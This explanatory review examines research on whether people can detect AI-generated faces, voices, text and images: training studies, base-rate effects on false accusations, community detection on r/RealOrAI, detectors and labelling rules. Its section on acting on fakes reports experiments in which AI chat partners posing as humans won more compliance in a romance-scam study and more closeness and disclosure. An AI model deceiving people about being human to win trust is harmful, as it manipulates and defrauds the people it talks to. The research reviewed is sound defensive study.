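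Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that, in Dawel's research, people rate generated faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The faces are therefore "average" without being plain. "Indistinguishable" is the wrong word for them, because people rate them differently from photographs even when they can't tell which faces are real.

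Some people make better use of such differences. Gray and colleagues tested *super-recognisers*, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, on 80 real faces and 80 generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. The super-recognisers, who had all scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on three face tests, identified 41% of the generated faces, compared with 30% and 31% in two groups with ordinary ability. These percentages cover only the generated faces, so a general tendency to answer "real" could explain some of the misses. But super-recognisers also did better when they saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one, a task in which favouring one answer doesn't help.

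### Training viewers to look for flaws

The simplest kind of training points out typical faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. Nightingale and Farid tested this training with the face set that the 2022 survey later used. A new group of participants, given a short lesson and feedback on every answer, classified 59% of the faces correctly, about ten percentage points more than untrained viewers.

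Such training often makes people more suspicious of real faces as well as generated ones. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, divided 184 people into two groups. Halfway through a set of 32 faces, one group learned to check the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn for faults, while the other had a coffee break. The trained group then caught more generated faces but also misjudged more real ones, and its overall advantage was moderate. Each person judged only 16 faces in the second half, so one more right answer raised their score by six percentage points. In a study by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real ones by five.

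Gray and colleagues' training took about five minutes. Participants saw six flawed faces with the faults pointed out, judged ten faces with feedback, and then saw the flawed faces again. Trained participants did better than untrained ones, and trained super-recognisers scored above chance. Part of the improvement on single faces may again have come from greater suspicion, but training also helped with side-by-side pairs, where being more suspicious doesn't help. Super-recognisers benefited about as much as everyone else. Gray and colleagues infer that their advantage comes from cues other than rendering faults, because they should have had less to learn if they already noticed those faults.

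The clearest exception to the pattern of growing suspicion comes from a study of 32 US government intelligence analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave them a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated pictures and seven real ones. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and a second set afterwards, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, though with so few analysts this estimate is rough (95% interval 0.7 to 27.7 points). The lesson had warned against relying too heavily on any single cue, which may have made the analysts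 less quick to judge a real photograph fake.

### Training on overall impressions

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, based their training on hyperrealism instead of faults. If people already sense that generated faces are more symmetrical and less memorable, they may only need to learn that these qualities suggest a face is generated. The 45 participants went through six blocks of 96 faces, each labelled as real or generated, and rated them on qualities such as symmetry or attractiveness. Nobody told them how to use these qualities. On new faces, average accuracy nearly doubled, everyone improved, and the best participants came close to a perfect score. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy.

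Average accuracy nearly doubled after training, but only the best participants approached 100%, so the average must have started well below 50%. Such a low score would be expected if untrained viewers were mistaking signs of a fake for signs of a real image. It also left far more room for improvement than a start at chance would have. In a control study, people took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new participants, who improved just as much.

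It is less clear that the six qualities caused the improvement. Participants also saw 576 labelled faces and might have learned from the labels alone. An earlier study by Bray and colleagues is some evidence against this, since familiarising people with labelled generated faces produced no significant improvement. A comparison group that saw all 576 labelled faces without rating them would show whether the labels were enough.

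None of these studies shows that training on images from one generator helps people recognise images from another. The analysts practised on images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and were tested on images from the same three generators. Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines to need revision as generators change. Dawel's team used StyleGAN faces and proposes testing other generators next. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* nevertheless presents the six markers as a guide to AI-generated faces in general.

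Typical-looking faces may remain a clue to AI generation for longer than misplaced teeth. A software update can remove a particular fault, but any generator that learns from many faces tends somewhat towards the typical. Users can counter that tendency, however. When Kamali and colleagues prepared their Stable Diffusion images in 2024, they used add-on models to give people wrinkles and other realistic imperfections.

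## What the finding says about deception

A fraud with a cloned voice works only if the victim fails to recognise the voice as machine-made, believes the story and sends the money. The survey measured only whether participants could recognise machine-made media, not whether they believed a news text or acted on one.

A person can fail to recognise AI-generated content without being misled about anything else. The survey's generated articles followed real news stories, so a reader who thought a human had written one could still get a roughly correct idea of the event. Generated content can also do harm when nobody is fooled about its origin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of generated child sexual abuse material.

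The report by Bengio and colleagues lists an experiment on political propaganda with 8,221 participants. AI-written text raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, and real covert propaganda written by people raised it by 23. The AI text was about as persuasive as the human text, at least when researchers asked for opinions soon after reading. A generator mainly offers a propagandist cheap writing, but Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

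### Judging without a warning

Frank and colleagues warned participants that fakes were present, and they suspect that people do worse in ordinary life, where they get no such warning. If so, the main difference would be a lower hit rate.

Kober and colleagues tested the effect of a warning in text chats. Participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% without that information. Ramos's review of 30 studies, which includes this experiment, lists only 21 participants for it, all women. If each figure is based on 21 people, the 95% intervals run from about 64% to 95% with the warning and from 32% to 71% without it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

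A warning is not enough by itself, because the survey's participants were warned and still scored close to 50%. A suspicious person in a chat can ask an odd question and judge the reply, but a viewer can't test a portrait this way.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, also suggests that people can miss a difference they are able to perceive. Participants exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, one human and one an AI model. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which. Random guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 times. But picking the machine out of two partners, knowing that one of them is a machine, is much easier than telling whether a single stranger is one.

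### What context adds

Most listening tests use short, neutral clips that, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, lack the urgency, claims of authority and emotional appeals of a scam call. These pressures could make a listener more or less careful. Even knowing the person in a video may not help. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study with 24 participants, accuracy was only 23% for high-quality deepfakes of familiar people. Familiarity may have made viewers less careful, or the generators may have had more footage of well-known faces to learn from.

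Context is more useful when people can look beyond the sample and discuss it with others. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures, videos and recordings and argue about whether they are real. Some posts are challenges, in which the poster knows the answer and gives it privately to a bot. After 12 hours the bot publishes the answer, along with a score that summarises what the commenters thought. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, compared the scores with the answers for 285 challenges.

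The community correctly judged 72.3% of the posts with verified answers. It identified 95 of the 119 AI posts and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for AI, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.27 and a bias (c) of −0.20. Forum members therefore leaned towards answering "AI", unlike the survey's participants. The verified answers may not be typical, since only 37% of challengers supplied one.

Pooling a few opinions did not help. Individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time, but on posts with exactly three such comments, the majority was right only 45% of the time. In most of those errors, the majority called a real post AI, as one would expect if most commenters share a bias and outvote those who don't. With four or more reasoned comments, the majority was right 85% of the time, though on just 27 posts.

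About 70% of the comments that gave a reason pointed to something in the sample itself, such as a hand or a shadow. Only 3.9% cited the sample's origin, for instance after a reverse image search. Yet origin came up in 20.6% of the bot's later summaries of whole discussions, and Elmas infers that a single good source can settle a discussion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it. These figures come from the challenges, where the rules forbid posting the answer, whereas 774 of the 821 summaries concern posts whose author was unsure of the answer.

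Most commenters who checked an item's origin concluded that it was real, and only 32% decided that it was AI. Checking sources may therefore be most useful for clearing genuine material of suspicion, which becomes more necessary as fakes become rarer.

### When fakes are rare

The German voice group, the survey's most successful, recognised 41.1% of fake recordings and wrongly called 23.1% of real ones fake. Half of the recordings in the survey were fake. If only 1 in 100 were fake, a listener with the same rates who heard 10,000 recordings would catch 41 of the 100 fakes but also call 2,287 of the 9,900 real recordings fake. Only 1.8% of the 2,328 recordings the listener called fake would actually be fake.

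In general, if *b* is the share of fakes, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of "fake" verdicts that are right = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The table applies this formula to four groups, with each group's hit and false-alarm rates held constant as fakes become rarer, though real people's rates might change.

| Group | Right when 1% are fake | Right when 10% are fake | Right when 50% are fake |
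|---|---|---|---|
| American listeners, 2022 survey | 1.1% | 10.5% | 51% |
| German listeners, 2022 survey | 1.8% | 16.5% | 64% |
| r/RealOrAI community | 2.4% | 21% | 71% |
| Viewers of ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 5.6% | 40% | 86% |

An American listener's judgement that a voice is fake barely changes the probability that it is. If only 1% of the portraits were fake, even the portrait viewers would be wrong in about 17 of every 18 cases where they called one fake.

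Telling people to be more suspicious makes their accusations less reliable. If the German listeners kept the same sensitivity but no longer favoured the answer "human", their hit rate would rise to about 60% and their false-alarm rate to about 40%. Among the 10,000 recordings, they would catch 19 more fakes but wrongly flag roughly 1,670 more real ones. The share of correct accusations would fall to 1.5%.

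Suspicion makes more sense where fakes are common or a mistake would do serious harm. An unexpected call asking for an urgent money transfer is far more likely to be fraudulent than a recording picked at random, whatever the voice sounds like. The person called can easily check by ringing the supposed caller back on a known number, which barely inconveniences a genuine caller.

### Acting on a fake

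There is less evidence on what people do after they fail to recognise a fake. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment by Mink and colleagues (2022) in which people with higher general trust were more likely to accept friend requests from machine-generated LinkedIn profiles. This extends the survey's finding about trust from how people judge fakes to how they act on them.

The romance-scam study measured compliance directly. The AI and human partners followed the same instructions for winning trust, and 46% of participants complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) presents this as direct evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators. However, the study had 22 participants, so the gap is about six people, and the human partners may have been less skilled than professional fraudsters.

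This comparison also doesn't show how much depended on participants mistaking the AI for a person. To measure that, researchers have to vary what people believe about their partner. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, did this and found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people also revealed more personal information when they believed the chatbot was a person. In relationships like these, failing to recognise a machine does make the later steps more likely.

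Little is known about how often such deception succeeds outside experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as relatives, but they find little systematic data on how frequent or costly these crimes are. They also show a steep rise since 2021 in incidents involving generated content, using a database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Those incidents include deepfake pornography as well as fraud, and the database counts reported events, not victims or money lost. Some cases are missing because victims are too embarrassed to report them, while growing public interest in AI may increase reporting. The database also doesn't measure how many victims would have believed the same story from a human impostor.

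Some of the fraud is mundane. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) mentions customers who allegedly claimed refunds using photographs altered with AI to make goods look rotten or damaged. The shopping platforms could not tell these photographs from genuine ones.

Evidence of political harm from AI-generated content is so far weaker than the survey's publicity suggested. In Ruhr University Bochum's press release, co-author Thorsten Holz calls AI-generated propaganda "a major threat to our democracy". Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that people shared the material widely. The 1% could be too low if whoever classified the posts missed the most convincing fakes.

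### Doubting what is real

People who learn to expect fakes may start to dismiss genuine recordings and photographs. On r/RealOrAI, a forum devoted to finding fakes, the odds that the community would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month between May 2025 and April 2026. The odds of catching an AI post rose at a similar rate, though that estimate is less certain, and overall accuracy showed no clear change. Members seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real posts from AI ones, although the real posts may also have become harder to judge. Members are probably also more suspicious than most people to begin with.

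Elmas warns that someone could cast doubt on authentic media by citing people's known error rate in telling real from fake. A person caught on camera doesn't need to prove that the footage is fake if the audience already thinks it might be. Tan and colleagues accept part of this risk when they argue that courts should treat all visual evidence as open to challenge. That protects against forged photographs, but it also burdens honest people whose only evidence is a photograph.

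### Detectors, labels and regulation

Frank and colleagues call for more research on automatic detection but doubt that it can be perfect. Tan and colleagues' experiment supports both positions. They took 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six generators produce a counterpart of each. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, never labelled a real photograph fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the two strongest generators.

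A detector with no false alarms would avoid the base-rate problem, but one that makes no errors on 200 real photographs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1 image in 100 were fake and the detector caught 5.9% of the fakes, only about 4% of the images it flagged would be fake. The more useful result may be that people and models mostly erred on different images, which is a reason to combine their judgements.

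Labels save people from having to guess whether something is AI-generated, provided that they notice and believe the labels. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed the fakes. Labels also reduce the closeness people feel towards a chatbot, but they have not proved effective against manipulation, since an argument can remain persuasive even when people know that a machine wrote it.

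Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content and markers in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output in machine-readable form and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Fraudsters have good reason to ignore these rules. Skilled users can remove watermarks, and metadata often disappears when people share a file on social media. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* reports a finding by the US standards agency NIST that people distrust authentic content more when its record of origin is incomplete or marked as falsified than when it has no record.

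Frank and colleagues doubt that detection can be perfect, so they want research to focus on how to live with generative AI. They propose studying how people perceive the same material in a news article, a social media post or an advertisement, and which uses people accept, from summaries of product reviews to chatbots for therapy. They think policymakers should then base regulation on that evidence. Their own survey provides little of it, because they showed every sample without context and never asked participants which uses they found acceptable.

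In the press release, the researchers also call for better media literacy and automated fact-checking. Their data give little support for media literacy, at least as a way of recognising fakes. Fact-checking is more promising against false news because checking whether a claim is true doesn't require knowing who or what wrote it.
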